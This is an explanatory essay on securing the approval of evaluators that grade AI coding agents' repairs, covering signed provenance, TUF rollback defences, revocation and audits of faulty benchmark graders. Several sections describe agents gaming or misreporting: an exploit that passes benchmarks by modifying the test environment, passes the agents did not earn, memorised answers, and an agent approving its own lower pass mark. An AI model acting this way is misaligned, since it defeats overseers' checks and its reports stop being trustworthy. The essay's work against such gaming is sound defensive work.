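Step 3 is easy to overlook. A build machine might sign a provenance statement about D1, a security scanner might sign a report about it, and the reviewer might sign a statement rejecting it. All of these would have the right digest and a valid signature, so a checker that skipped step 3 could treat a rejection as an approval.

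SLSA's format also requires software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so that old programs can read newer statements. This is risky for approvals, because if the company added an expiry date to an existing type of claim, a standard checker would ignore the date and keep accepting the approval after it expired. The company should define its own type, as in the example, and have its checker reject any statement with a missing or unknown field.

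### Provenance and records of verdicts

Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added a Source Track, which covers threats that arise when people write, review and manage source code. According to SLSA's *What's new*, level 2 of this track focuses on the code's history and provenance, and level 3 on continuously enforcing technical controls. The Build Track covers how people turn source code into finished files.

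For the billing grader, this evidence could show that the script came from the company's own repository and that the repository enforced its rules throughout. The reviewer wouldn't have to ask where the script came from, but she would still have to find out whether its tests measure good billing.

SLSA's verification summary is useful for another part of the system. A verifier checks some software against a policy and signs the result, so that other people can rely on it without repeating the work. This is close to what the billing grader does to repairs. The format could hold its verdicts as follows:

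| Field in the summary | Billing verdict |
|---|---|
| Subject | Digest of the repaired program |
| Verifier | The machine that ran the grader |
| Policy | The billing evaluator, with digest D1 |
| Result | Passed or failed |
| Time | When the grader finished |

SLSA requires a policy's address but only recommends its digest, and the verification time has been optional since version 1.1. The company should require both the digest and the time.

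A summary can also count the software's dependencies at each SLSA level. An empty count means the software has no dependencies, while a missing count means the verifier makes no claim about them. The company should draw the same distinction in its approvals, or somebody may take a reviewer's silence about libraries to mean that the script doesn't use any.

According to SLSA, a verification summary gives no protection if someone, such as a malicious insider, compromises the verifier. Whoever controls the grading machine's key can sign "passed" for anything. The company has to keep that key away from the coding agent, as it does with the reviewer's key.

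### Public logs

Suppose a thief steals the reviewer's private key and signs an approval for an evaluator with a pass mark of 2. The signature is valid, and the reviewer may never find out about it. If signatures are recorded in a public log, she can check the log for approvals she didn't sign.

Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software, and Rekor is its public log. fortiss' *in-toto Type Data Documentation*, a copy of part of Rekor's documentation, describes a type of log entry for in-toto claims. If the company's checker accepted only approvals in such a log, the thief would have to publish the false approval to use it. The reviewer could watch the log for entries signed with her key and report the false one. The log wouldn't prevent the theft or stop the checker from accepting the approval before she noticed.

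*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system that keeps signed evidence of what AI agents do, including a log built on a Merkle tree. A saved checkpoint of this log serves the same purpose as an outside copy of a hash chain's latest digest, but the log proves nothing about a record that was never added to it.

A dishonest log operator could also show different histories to different people, such as hiding the false approval from the reviewer while showing it to the checker. In NovaFabric, independent witnesses sign each checkpoint so that everyone can confirm they are looking at the same log.

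A public log would reveal the company's reviewers and the uses they approve. A company that wants to keep these private can run an internal log with outside witnesses, or publish only digests.

### Refusing an old version

In June the company adds euro invoices to its tests. The reviewer approves the improved evaluator, whose digest is D3. The old record for D1 still has a valid signature and won't expire until September. If somebody restores the old files, the lookup rule returns the automatic level.

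Software distributors call this a rollback attack. An attacker offers a user an old, genuine version of a program because it has a known fault. The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification for software-update systems that defends against it with a set of signed files:

| Role in TUF | What it signs | Billing equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for the other roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Who may approve evaluators |
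| Targets | The digests and sizes of trusted files | A list of current evaluators |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current lists | Which lists belong together |
| Timestamp | The digest and version of the latest snapshot | A frequent confirmation that nothing newer exists |

The important change is replacing separate approvals with a numbered list. Suppose list 7 contains D1, the old evaluator's digest. When the reviewer approves D3, she signs list 8, which contains D3 but not D1, and the checker stores the number 8. If somebody restores the old evaluator, D1's original signature is still valid, but the checker won't run the evaluator because D1 isn't in list 8. If they restore list 7 as well, the checker rejects it because 7 is lower than 8.

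The snapshot matters if different people maintain different lists. Suppose one team approves rubrics and another approves judge models, and a new rubric works properly only with a new model. An attacker could offer the checker the new rubric list with the old model list. Both lists are genuine, but they were never current at the same time. The snapshot contains the version numbers of both lists, so the checker can reject this combination.

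Version numbers don't protect a machine that has never received list 8. An attacker who blocks its connection could keep it on list 7 indefinitely, which is known in TUF as a freeze attack. Metere's rising version numbers have the same gap. TUF closes it with expiry dates. An automatic service signs a new timestamp at short intervals, and a machine that can't get a fresh one stops the update and reports the problem. The billing checker should also stop grading automatically in that case.

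The timestamp's lifetime limits how many verdicts a machine cut off from the network can issue with D1 after the company withdraws its approval. The billing company grades about 33 repairs a day, so a one-day timestamp allows about 33 more verdicts and a 30-day timestamp allows about 1,000. A shorter lifetime is safer, but it makes a fault in the signing service more likely to outlast the timestamp and stop all automatic grading. An offline machine can detect an edit by itself, but it needs recent information to learn that the company has withdrawn an approval.

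### When the rollback check fails

The checker has to store the highest version number it has seen, and the coding agent must not be able to change that number. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* similarly warns that software on a small device could bring back an older valid version if the program that starts the device can't protect its rollback counter from that software.

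Code can also store the version number correctly but fail to use it. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-29173* describes this fault in go-tuf, a TUF implementation. For every role except root, the program ignored the lists it already trusted and compared the new version number with zero, so it accepted any genuine list, however old. The company could catch such a mistake by giving its checker an old list and confirming that the checker rejects it.

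An attacker with a stolen signing key might instead set the number too high. If they publish list 2,000,000,000, the checkers will treat the company's real list 9 as old, and the company won't be able to approve or withdraw anything. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. MITRE's *MID-030* warns that a similar attack could leave a device inoperable. To recover, the company replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys, and each checker then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files and starts again from the new ones.

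### Withdrawing approval from a defective evaluator

Suppose an engineer discovers that the tests don't cover euros before anyone has written better ones. The company can sign list 8 without D1 or a replacement. Once a checker receives the list, the grader falls to the untrusted level and people read every repair. If the tests are still useful for dollar invoices, the list could keep D1 at the advisory level instead.

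TUF uses the same method to withdraw authority from people. A role that has delegated trust to someone can cancel it at any time by signing new metadata without that delegation. If a reviewer leaves the company, the next version names her successor instead.

The company could also sign a separate in-toto statement that D1 is defective, which can give the reason, the date and the name of the person who found the fault. But the checker shouldn't rely on this statement alone, because an attacker could hide it and the checker would then find only D1's approval. Hiding information doesn't help the attacker if the checker uses a current list, because an evaluator that isn't on the list has no approval.

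An auditor may still need to run D1 to reproduce an old verdict. The company can allow this on a machine whose results never reach the release system.

### What to do with verdicts already issued

Removing D1 from the list stops new verdicts but leaves the repairs it accepted in the product. Which of them the company should recheck depends on why it withdrew the approval:

| Reason for the withdrawal | Verdicts in doubt |
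|---|---|
| The approval expired, or a version with new features replaced it | None for this reason alone |
| The evaluator has a defect | All of D1's verdicts, from the first day |
| Somebody stole the reviewer's key | Those from evaluators whose approvals date from after the theft, or have no reliable date |
| Something outside the digest changed, such as a library | Those between the change and its discovery |

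The euro fault belongs in the second row. D1 had no euro tests when it was approved, so a verdict from March is as doubtful as one from the day before the discovery. The company should record the reason with each withdrawal, because a reader who sees only the date might conclude that the earlier verdicts are sound.

Suppose D1 graded 3,000 repairs in three months and accepted 60% of them. The company looks up D1 in its verdict records and finds the 1,800 accepted repairs. The 1,200 rejected ones can wait, because they never reached a customer. Once the reviewer has approved D3, it regrades the 1,800 automatically. If 2% fail, people have to examine 36 repairs and perhaps remove them from the product. The company adds the new verdicts to the log and keeps the old ones, which show what it relied on at the time. Regrading is possible only if the company has stored the repairs themselves as well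 as their digests.

After the tj-actions attack, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, recommended a similar recall in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025). It told organisations to find every project that had used any version of the action between the start of 12 March and noon on 15 March. If a project had run the malicious code, they had to look for exposed secrets and replace any they found.

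This recall used a period because a label such as v44 didn't identify which code had run. A period is hard to set correctly. CISA's began two days before the date on which GCVE says the attacker moved the labels, and it ended ten hours before GitHub, by StepSecurity's account, restored the clean repository. A project that had logged the digest of the code it ran could have searched for the malicious commit directly. The billing company can search this way for D1, but it would have to use dates for a library outside the digest.

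The harm can also spread beyond the repairs that D1 accepted, because a later repair may copy a faulty tax function from an earlier one. NovaFabric stores links between agents' runs so that an investigator can find which runs a faulty input affected. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, 99% of queries that followed five links finished within 45.5 milliseconds on a graph of ten million links, so speed isn't the main obstacle. The test graph had a link type for a run that started another run, but the format that NovaFabric actually uses doesn't, so an investigator could miss some of the affected work.

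### XZ Utils and a second approver

In 2024, a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used set of file-compression tools, released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. No signature check on the maintainer's key could have stopped this, because he was entitled to publish releases, and anyone who trusted him as the publisher got the backdoor as an ordinary update.

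A company that had approved an earlier release of XZ Utils by its digest would have stayed on that release until somebody reviewed the new one. This delay is useful because other people may discover the backdoor first. But if the reviewer missed the backdoor and approved the new digest, the check would have passed every time. In the tj-actions attack, pinning protected projects even if nobody examined the malicious code. With XZ Utils, anyone who wanted the new release would have depended on a reviewer to find a backdoor that its author had carefully hidden.

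One response is to require approval from a second person. NovaFabric supports this by having the author of a change sign a proposal. The approver then signs an approval that contains the proposal's digest, so nobody can attach the approval to a different proposal. NovaFabric rejects the two if the same key signed both. An auditor can check all this without access to the company's servers.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that this shows only that two different keys authorised the change, and one person can hold both. The organisation that issues the keys must make sure they belong to different people. TUF has the same limit. It can require signatures from, say, two of three keys, and it counts each key only once, but it can't check who is using them. NovaFabric also can't detect a false record signed with a legitimate key. His published results cover tampering, replay and speed, among other things,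 but include no test of the linked approvals.

For the billing evaluator, the company could issue one signing key to each employee and make the checker look up both names in the staff directory. The coding agent must not have access to either key, or it could propose a lower pass mark and approve it too. The second person also has to examine the evaluator independently, because if she signs whatever her colleague proposes, only one person has reviewed it.

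## When the bytes are unchanged and the verdict is wrong

The billing company can hash every dependency, lock its approval records away from the agent and still accept bad repairs, because the evaluator it protects so carefully may be wrong. It is tempting to reason that a reviewer approved the grader and nobody has changed it since, so its verdicts must be correct. That conclusion needs four more premises:

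- The review was sound, which it wasn't if the reviewer overlooked the missing euro tests.
- The reviewer saw the bytes that the system hashed, and not some other version or a partial view of them.
- The evaluator resists the work it judges, so a repair can't get a high mark except by being good.
- The evaluator's purpose still holds. Tests for a business that sells only in dollars stop being adequate when it starts selling in Europe.

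Any of these can fail while the digest is still D1.

### Two benchmarks that had passed review

Some of the best evidence of approved but faulty evaluators comes from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI models. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses old bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass hidden tests from the original fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three software experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, a level of scrutiny that few companies will give their own graders. It released 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified.

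OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of this set. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working fix without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out, such as two extra bugs in a problem described as having one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

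OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would be faulty. The selection also favoured finding tests that reject correct solutions, since tests that accept wrong ones make a model fail less often. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study that found 26 problems in the same set whose tests accepted wrong solutions.

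OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken ones among them would add to these counts.

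SWE-bench Pro had the same two types of fault, along with misleading task descriptions and tests so thin that an incomplete repair could pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, thin tests were the problem the engineers named most often, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Thin tests are the more dangerous fault for the billing company because a bad repair can pass without complaint until a customer gets a wrong invoice, whereas people will complain about a test that wastes their time by rejecting good repairs.

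OpenAI conducted both audits and sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail. But the SWE-bench Verified audit lists specific problems that anyone can check, and The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, an analytics firm, had removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index before OpenAI published the second audit. The percentages are still one company's estimates. A digest check could not have caught the faults in the tests, though, because the benchmarks were released with them.

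### Six reviews of one specification

Philipp had a similar experience with a specification that his AI agents wrote. His validator checks the queries that Verus sends to its solver, and it needs a formal definition of Verus's intermediate language to decide whether a query has its intended meaning. The definition failed four of its six independent reviews before he froze it, even though the validator reported full success every time.

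The reviewers found that the definition allowed false statements as axioms. Some names took the wrong meaning from the expression around them, and quoted and unquoted names could be confused. In the fourth review, a reviewer crafted a symbol that two of the programs split differently, which got a false proof through the whole system.

The validator compares each query with the definition, so if the definition is wrong, a query can match it exactly, pass, and still be wrong. Rerunning the validator couldn't reveal these faults, and the agents' own tests had passed too. The reviewers found them by building counterexamples, specific inputs that the system should have rejected.

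He found the same weakness in the tests of one of his input-reading programs. A reviewer made 18 deliberate changes to the program, and the agents' tests missed 15 of them. Three of those could have led to a false result, including one that mixed up "greater than" and "greater than or equal to". The agents wrote 101 more tests, which catch all 18 changes.

Philipp also knows of three bugs in the version of Verus he uses, each of which lets an ordinary program pass verification with a false claim. He argues that his results still hold because every certificate must also pass a checker that doesn't run Verus. The billing company could likewise have two graders with different designs judge its riskiest repairs.

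### A specification that permits an unwanted checker

A specification can be correct in everything it states and still leave out something that matters. Philipp analyses this using the frozen specification for one of his proof checkers. The checker receives a formula f and a proof p that f has no solution. The specification requires only soundness:

if the checker accepts p for f, then f has no solution

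The theorem doesn't require the checker to accept anything. It is satisfied by a checker that rejects every proof, one that works normally until a hidden trigger makes it reject valid proofs, or one that secretly copies its input somewhere else. All of these would pass verification, and Philipp's tool for finding hidden bypasses wouldn't flag them because they contain none. He bases this argument on the theorem's wording and on what each of his safeguards examines.

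He had a good reason to put soundness first, since a wrongly rejected proof never leads anyone to believe a false claim. But someone who controlled the trigger could block results they didn't like. His specification limits wrong rejections only through 14 worked examples and a set of benchmarks. A completeness theorem would add the missing requirement:

if p is a valid proof that f has no solution, then the checker accepts p

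Together, the two conditions leave the checker's output undetermined only when p is invalid and f has no solution. Neither condition forbids copying the input, so ruling that out requires a separate argument.

The billing reviewer could make the same omission if her guidelines said only that the grader must never pass a repair that breaks tax totals. A grader that failed every repair from one team would comply with that rule, so she also has to decide which repairs the grader must accept.

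### Testing an evaluator before approving it

Zhang and colleagues wanted AI agents to write evaluators, and planned to judge those evaluators by how often they agreed with the official evaluators of existing benchmarks. They first had to find out which official verdicts they could trust, so they gave each official evaluator attempts whose correctness they already knew or could establish independently. These included the reference solution and an empty attempt. On some benchmarks they also made near-misses, such as the reference solution with one step missing, and equivalents, which are correct but differ from the reference.

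They set five conditions, which carry over easily to the billing grader:

| Condition | Test for the billing grader |
|---|---|
| It accepts the reference solution | A repair that the company knows to be good scores at least 8 |
| It accepts some attempts and rejects others | The unrepaired program scores below 8 |
| The attempts expose a deleted check | If an engineer removes one test from a copy of the script, at least one sample repair gets a different verdict |
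| A person explains every unexpected verdict | She decides whether the sample repair or the grader is at fault |
| Repeated runs agree | Three runs on every sample repair give the same verdicts |

The condition about deleted checks tests the sample repairs as well as the grader. If an engineer removes the tax test and no verdict changes, either the test does nothing or none of the samples contains a fault that only this test would catch. In both cases, the earlier good results were no evidence that the grader can detect tax errors.

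Applied to six benchmarks, this approach and a related audit confirmed many defects in the official evaluators:

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept a near-miss, and in 24 more the database comparison can't distinguish a correct run from doing nothing |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes missing |
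| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 accept a defective output |

The counts in the last two rows are low partly because the reference solution didn't work properly on many of those tasks in the researchers' own setup, so they could test only 33 and 39 of them.

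Most of the defects made the evaluators too lenient. One evaluator in Agents' Last Exam grades a program that processes customer transactions. It compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". In τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a bank, an agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 tasks.

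The MCP-Atlas results matter for the billing rubric because both use a language model as the judge. The MCP-Atlas judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 of the 500 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40. The billing reviewer therefore can't assume that the judge will apply an exact limit just because the rubric contains one.

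Bhardwaj and colleagues had a check for invented legal citations that passed review, but it searched only for citations to the series of law reports on its reference list. It therefore never examined an invented case from any other series. A reviewer who tried one such citation as a near-miss would have found the fault.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an evaluator must pass the five conditions to be trusted, but that passing them is not enough. They tested all five only on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified. They also constructed most of the attempts themselves, and real agents may make mistakes that are harder to detect.

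Their results for SWE-bench Verified show how much the conditions can miss. They tested 140 of its problems and 138 passed, although OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% of the full set is faulty. (The 138 problems OpenAI audited were a different selection.) This is probably because the only correct attempt they used on this benchmark was the reference solution. Tests that require a function called get_annotation will accept the reference, which contains it. Only a correct solution from someone who hadn't seen the reference would expose the fault. The billing reviewer should therefore collect good repairs from several engineers who worked separately.

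If AI agents write the evaluator, it will probably reject more correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, the evaluators that Veritas generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

### What the approver sees and what she signs

An approval can also fail because the reviewer read something other than what the system hashed. Suppose she starts reading the rubric in her browser at 10:00, somebody saves a new version at 10:20, and she clicks "approve" at 10:30. The software hashes the new version. Her signature is genuine and the digest will match on every later run, but she has never seen the approved text.

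The reviewer's screen can also omit parts of a file that hasn't changed. A web page may hide comments in the rubric's source text or cut off a long file, but the language model that judges repairs gets the whole text. An author could use the hidden part for an instruction that affects the marks. This resembles the case where two of Philipp's programs read one file differently, except that here one of the readers is a person.

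The most serious case is a compromised review program, which could display a harmless rubric and send the digest of a different one to her key for signing. A separate signing device that keeps her private key safe wouldn't help if it showed her only the digest's 64 characters, because she can't tell from them which rubric she is signing.

The review software should copy the files when the reviewer opens them, show her the full copy, including hidden characters, and hash that same copy when she approves. For an important evaluator, she could also read the files on a second machine that computes the digest independently, then sign only if the two digests match. An attacker would then have to compromise both machines.

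### Passing without doing good work

An evaluator that gives correct verdicts on honest work may fail when someone tries to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The official evaluators ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, then accepted the output as genuine. A digest of the test files can't prevent this, because the weakness is in the environment where the tests run.

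In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents had earned the passes that a benchmark recorded. For each of 84 passes from Agents' Last Exam, they checked whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same result again on the saved output, whether the agent computed its answer, whether it reported its work truthfully, and whether it got a similar score when it repeated the task. Only 19 of the 84 passed all four checks. Some recorded passes scored zero when the researchers reran the grader, and every model had passes with no trace of a computation behind the answer.

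Not all of these failures come from bad evaluators. On 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model, the agent's results varied between pass, partial credit and failure over five attempts, and a perfect grader would record that variation too. The check for computation can also miss an invented value that the agent passed through a program. Still, a pass that the grader itself doesn't reproduce is poor evidence of a good repair.

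Repeated attempts also weaken an evaluator. Suppose the billing grader accepts a bad repair with probability α, and the agent may submit m bad repairs for the same bug. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − α)^m

With α at 2%, a single attempt has a 2% chance of passing, but ten attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that reported reliability figures usually ignore the number of attempts. They also warn that α might rise with each attempt, because each rejection gives the agent information about the grader. The approval record should therefore limit how many times an agent may resubmit a repair.

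The billing grader can also pass a bad repair because of how it combines its marks. Suppose the tests contribute up to seven points and the language model up to three. A repair that loses a point for a failed tax test can still score 9 if the model is persuaded to give it full marks. Bhardwaj and colleagues would accept a repair only if the fixed tests and the model each accept it separately. Adding the model this way can't let more bad repairs through, however poor its judgment, because any repair that passes both would have passed the tests alone. But the model may reject some good repairs.

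### A true certificate that misleads

The company might buy its judge model from a provider that refuses to reveal the weights. Some certification schemes for such models use zero-knowledge proofs, which let the provider prove a claim about the model without revealing it. An auditor could use such a proof to check that the model reached a certain accuracy on a fixed test set.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can engineer the training data to produce a model that is over 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The certificate is true, and the provider doesn't need to change the model afterwards. The buyer wrongly assumes that the audit result applies to other data, which many of these schemes never guaranteed. Luck and colleagues propose stricter security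 definitions and a general design that they prove meets them.

The billing company could face the same problem with a judge whose provider knew the sample repairs in advance. A simple defence is to fix the model before choosing fresh samples at random, and to prevent the provider from changing it after seeing them. A judge that is right 30% of the time would then have about a 1 in 10^50 chance of getting at least 99 of 100 samples right, assuming its answers are independent.

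### Mistakes that the agent and the evaluator share

The company can keep the coding agent from writing to the evaluator, but the two can still make the same mistake. Suppose the same AI model writes the repairs and wrote the grading script. If it tends to treat every currency as having cents, it may write a repair that rounds Japanese invoices wrongly and a test suite that has no Japanese invoices. The bad repair then passes without any tampering.

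Bhardwaj and colleagues require an evaluator that the agent can't write to, but warn that this doesn't make the agent's and evaluator's errors independent. Suppose the agent mishandles such currencies in 10% of its repairs, and 10% of the test suites it might write would miss the mistake. Then 1% of all repairs would be faulty and still pass if the two errors were independent, but 10% would if they always occurred together.

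Related work by some of the same researchers suggests that models fail together. When two copies of one model worked on a task in sequence, both failed in 90% of the cases in which at least one did. Using a different model reduced this overlap, but just changing the vendor didn't. These results are for two agents doing work, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for an agent and an evaluator. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose testing this by having one model plant faults, then comparing how many get past checks written by the same model and by a different one.

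The same concern applies to the agents that reviewed Philipp's definition of Verus's language, since almost all his agents used the same model. He thinks the danger is smaller for proofs, because different software checks the proofs for his two checkers. He has no such protection for specifications and reviews, and he suggests using a second family of models. The billing company could go further and have a person write some of the sample repairs without seeing the grading script.

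### When the evaluator outlives its purpose

An evaluator that was adequate when the reviewer approved it can stop measuring what she cared about. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, which also had faulty tests. Its problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code, so a model that remembers the answer can pass without the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems.

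Memory also helps a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't ask for. The model mentioned in its reasoning that the software had gained a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and used it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting the scores.

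The billing grader could become unreliable in the same way if a new version of the coding agent had trained on the company's repository, which contains the sample invoices and their correct totals. A repair might then produce the expected totals for those invoices but get other customers' bills wrong. The company can reduce this risk by keeping some invoices out of the repository and replacing them regularly.

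Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish two ways a check decays as its surroundings change. A stale check relies on old reference data and starts to reject good work, as the billing grader would if a tax rate changed. People complain, so the problem is soon noticed. A hollow check no longer tests what it was written to test, because the structure of the work has changed, and this is harder to detect. If the company moved its tax calculation into a new program, for instance, the grader might keep testing the old one and give every repair full marks. The reviewer can look for this when the approval expires, but she will find it only if she tries the grader on recent repairs, including some she knows are bad.

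## Re-approval after harmless edits, and looser alternatives

If an engineer corrects a spelling mistake in a comment in the grading script, the billing evaluator loses its approval. The computer ignores comments, so the script will still mark every repair exactly as before. The company may reasonably ask whether the rule should exempt such edits.

### Why the strict rule has no exceptions

An exception would need a way to recognise harmless edits, but no program can tell, for every pair of grading scripts, whether the two always give the same verdicts. Given the approved script A and any other program P, one can write a script B that first runs P to the end, ignores the result, and then does whatever A does. B gives the same verdicts as A if P eventually stops, and no verdict if P runs forever. A program that could always compare A with B could therefore work out whether any given program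 eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The proof concerns arbitrary programs, but many specific pairs are easy to compare. A tool can recognise a spelling correction in a comment, for instance. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Adding a # at the start of a line can turn a Python test into a comment, so the script no longer runs it. Changing "mark >= 8" to "mark > 8" makes the evaluator reject every repair that scores exactly 8.

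Edits to the rubric are harder still, because a language model reads every word of it. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) studied a model that scored sets of training examples on their company's platform. Its instructions were to penalise sets in which a few tasks supplied most of the examples. With the original wording, it scored such a set at 0.10 or less in none of 30 runs. When the researchers stated the same criterion as a numerical limit, it did so in all 30.

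Comparing digests doesn't require judging what an edit means, so an agent can't change the result by arguing that its edit is harmless. To keep the edit, it has to get a reviewer to approve it.

### The cost of reviewing every edit

A grader with a wide digest might lose its approval 143 times a year, by the earlier estimate. A company with three or four such graders would have about 40 edits to review each month. At 30 minutes each, that is 20 hours a month, or six working weeks a year.

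Suppose the reviewer has only five hours a month for this work, which leaves seven and a half minutes per edit. Suppose also that one edit in 40 is harmful, and that she catches 90% of harmful edits in a careful review but only 30% in a hurried one. She would miss about one of the year's 12 harmful edits if she reviewed carefully, and about eight if she hurried. These rates are invented, but a hurried approval does produce the same kind of record as a careful one, and the checker accepts both.

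Metere's warning about constant requests applies here too, though he doesn't measure the effect. Zhang and Zhang (2026) similarly argue in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that users get tired of being asked when an AI agent's permissions are so narrow that they have to keep renewing them. A strict rule with careless reviews could protect the company less than a looser rule with careful ones. If a reliable tool could clear 30 of the 40 edits, the reviewer could spend half an hour on each of the other ten in the same five hours.

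Strictness also discourages improvements. An engineer who notices that the tests contain no euro invoices may put off adding them if doing so will stop automatic grading for a week.

### Validated cryptography and its repairs

The same conflict arises under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and make signatures. An accredited laboratory tests a module, and a programme run by the standards agency NIST reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate for particular versions. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, includes such a module. According to OpenSSL's *README FIPS*, validation takes too long to repeat for every minor release, and anyone who needs a validated module must build it from a certified version.

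OpenSSL's certificate for version 3.1.2 of the module lasts until March 2030. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists six flaws fixed in its modules since that version, one of which affects only a newer module. Another could let an attacker learn about a private key from how long the module takes to make certain signatures. OpenSSL fixed this flaw in version 3.1.8, but the certificate covers 3.1.2, so a user who installs the repaired module loses validated status. OpenSSL advises users who keep the certified version to avoid making these signatures where an attacker could be running code in the same data centre.

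In *FIPS Certification*, a 2016 message to an OpenSSL mailing list, Steve Marquess called validated cryptography "necessarily inferior" to the ordinary version in security, performance and maintainability. He advised people to use it only if they had to.

The programme has faster routes for repairs. atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020) describes the rules under the previous version of the standard. When a change fixed a publicly catalogued vulnerability, the laboratory repeated only the relevant tests, NIST waived its fee, and the certificate kept its old expiry date. If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts had changed, the module needed the equivalent of a new validation. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* also describes separate routes for changes that don't affect security, vulnerability fixes, larger updates and full submissions.

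The wait can still be long. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks an Intel module that waited 250 days for its review to start and spent at least 341 days in the queue altogether. This is only one case, and the entry doesn't give the type of submission. NIST generally favours fixing a known risk quickly and then getting the updated module through an expedited validation, but leaves the decision to each organisation.

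The billing company could copy the idea of different routes for different edits, but it shouldn't choose the route by the amount of changed text, since one character can disable a test. It could also limit the problem as OpenSSL does. OpenSSL lets users run the unchanged validated module with newer versions of the rest of the library. Most of the library's flaws lie outside that module, so users can install most repairs without affecting the certificate.

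### Carrying an approval across trivial edits

Administrators of Gerrit, a code-review tool, can let a reviewer's vote carry over to a new version of a proposed change if only its description is different. They can also allow this when a programmer moves the same change onto a newer copy of the project without conflicts. In the second case, the lines the reviewer read are the same, but the code around them may have changed. If the grading script calls a rounding function that somebody has since altered, the old vote covers a script that now behaves differently.

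The billing company could write a tool that removes the comments from both versions of the script and compares what remains. If they match, the tool would sign an approval record for the new digest that identifies the human approval it relied on. The lookup rule would stay the same, but the company would have to trust the tool and protect its signing key.

Even an edit to a comment can change how a program runs. Python checks the first two lines of a file for a comment that specifies the text encoding, so an edit to those lines can change how Python reads the rest of the file. The tool should refuse to clear such an edit. It should also refuse to clear any edit to the rubric, because the judge model reads all of it.

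A looser tool might also clear any edit of one or two lines. Twenty such edits could then change up to 40 lines without anyone reviewing them. To prevent this, the tool should compare each new version with the last one a person read.

### Certifying a property

In 2004 Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed property-based attestation. A computer could already prove to another which programs it was running by reporting their digests. But every update changed the digests, and the other computer needed a list of all the acceptable ones. Under their proposal, the first computer would instead prove that it had a required property, whichever programs it used. Both sides must trust somebody to establish which programs have the property.

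For the billing company, the property might be that the grader closely agrees with judgments people have already made on a set of repairs. Any version of the grader with this property would keep its automatic level. But the test for the property is itself an evaluator, so it needs its own approval. The test can also miss faults, since a grader would pass if it judged those repairs correctly but accepted all others.

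Wang and Qi propose measuring this kind of agreement with what they call verifier strength, a correlation between a verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference. A perfect verifier gets 1, and one that always gives the same verdict gets 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading because if 60% of repairs are good, a verifier that accepts everything is right 60% of the time.

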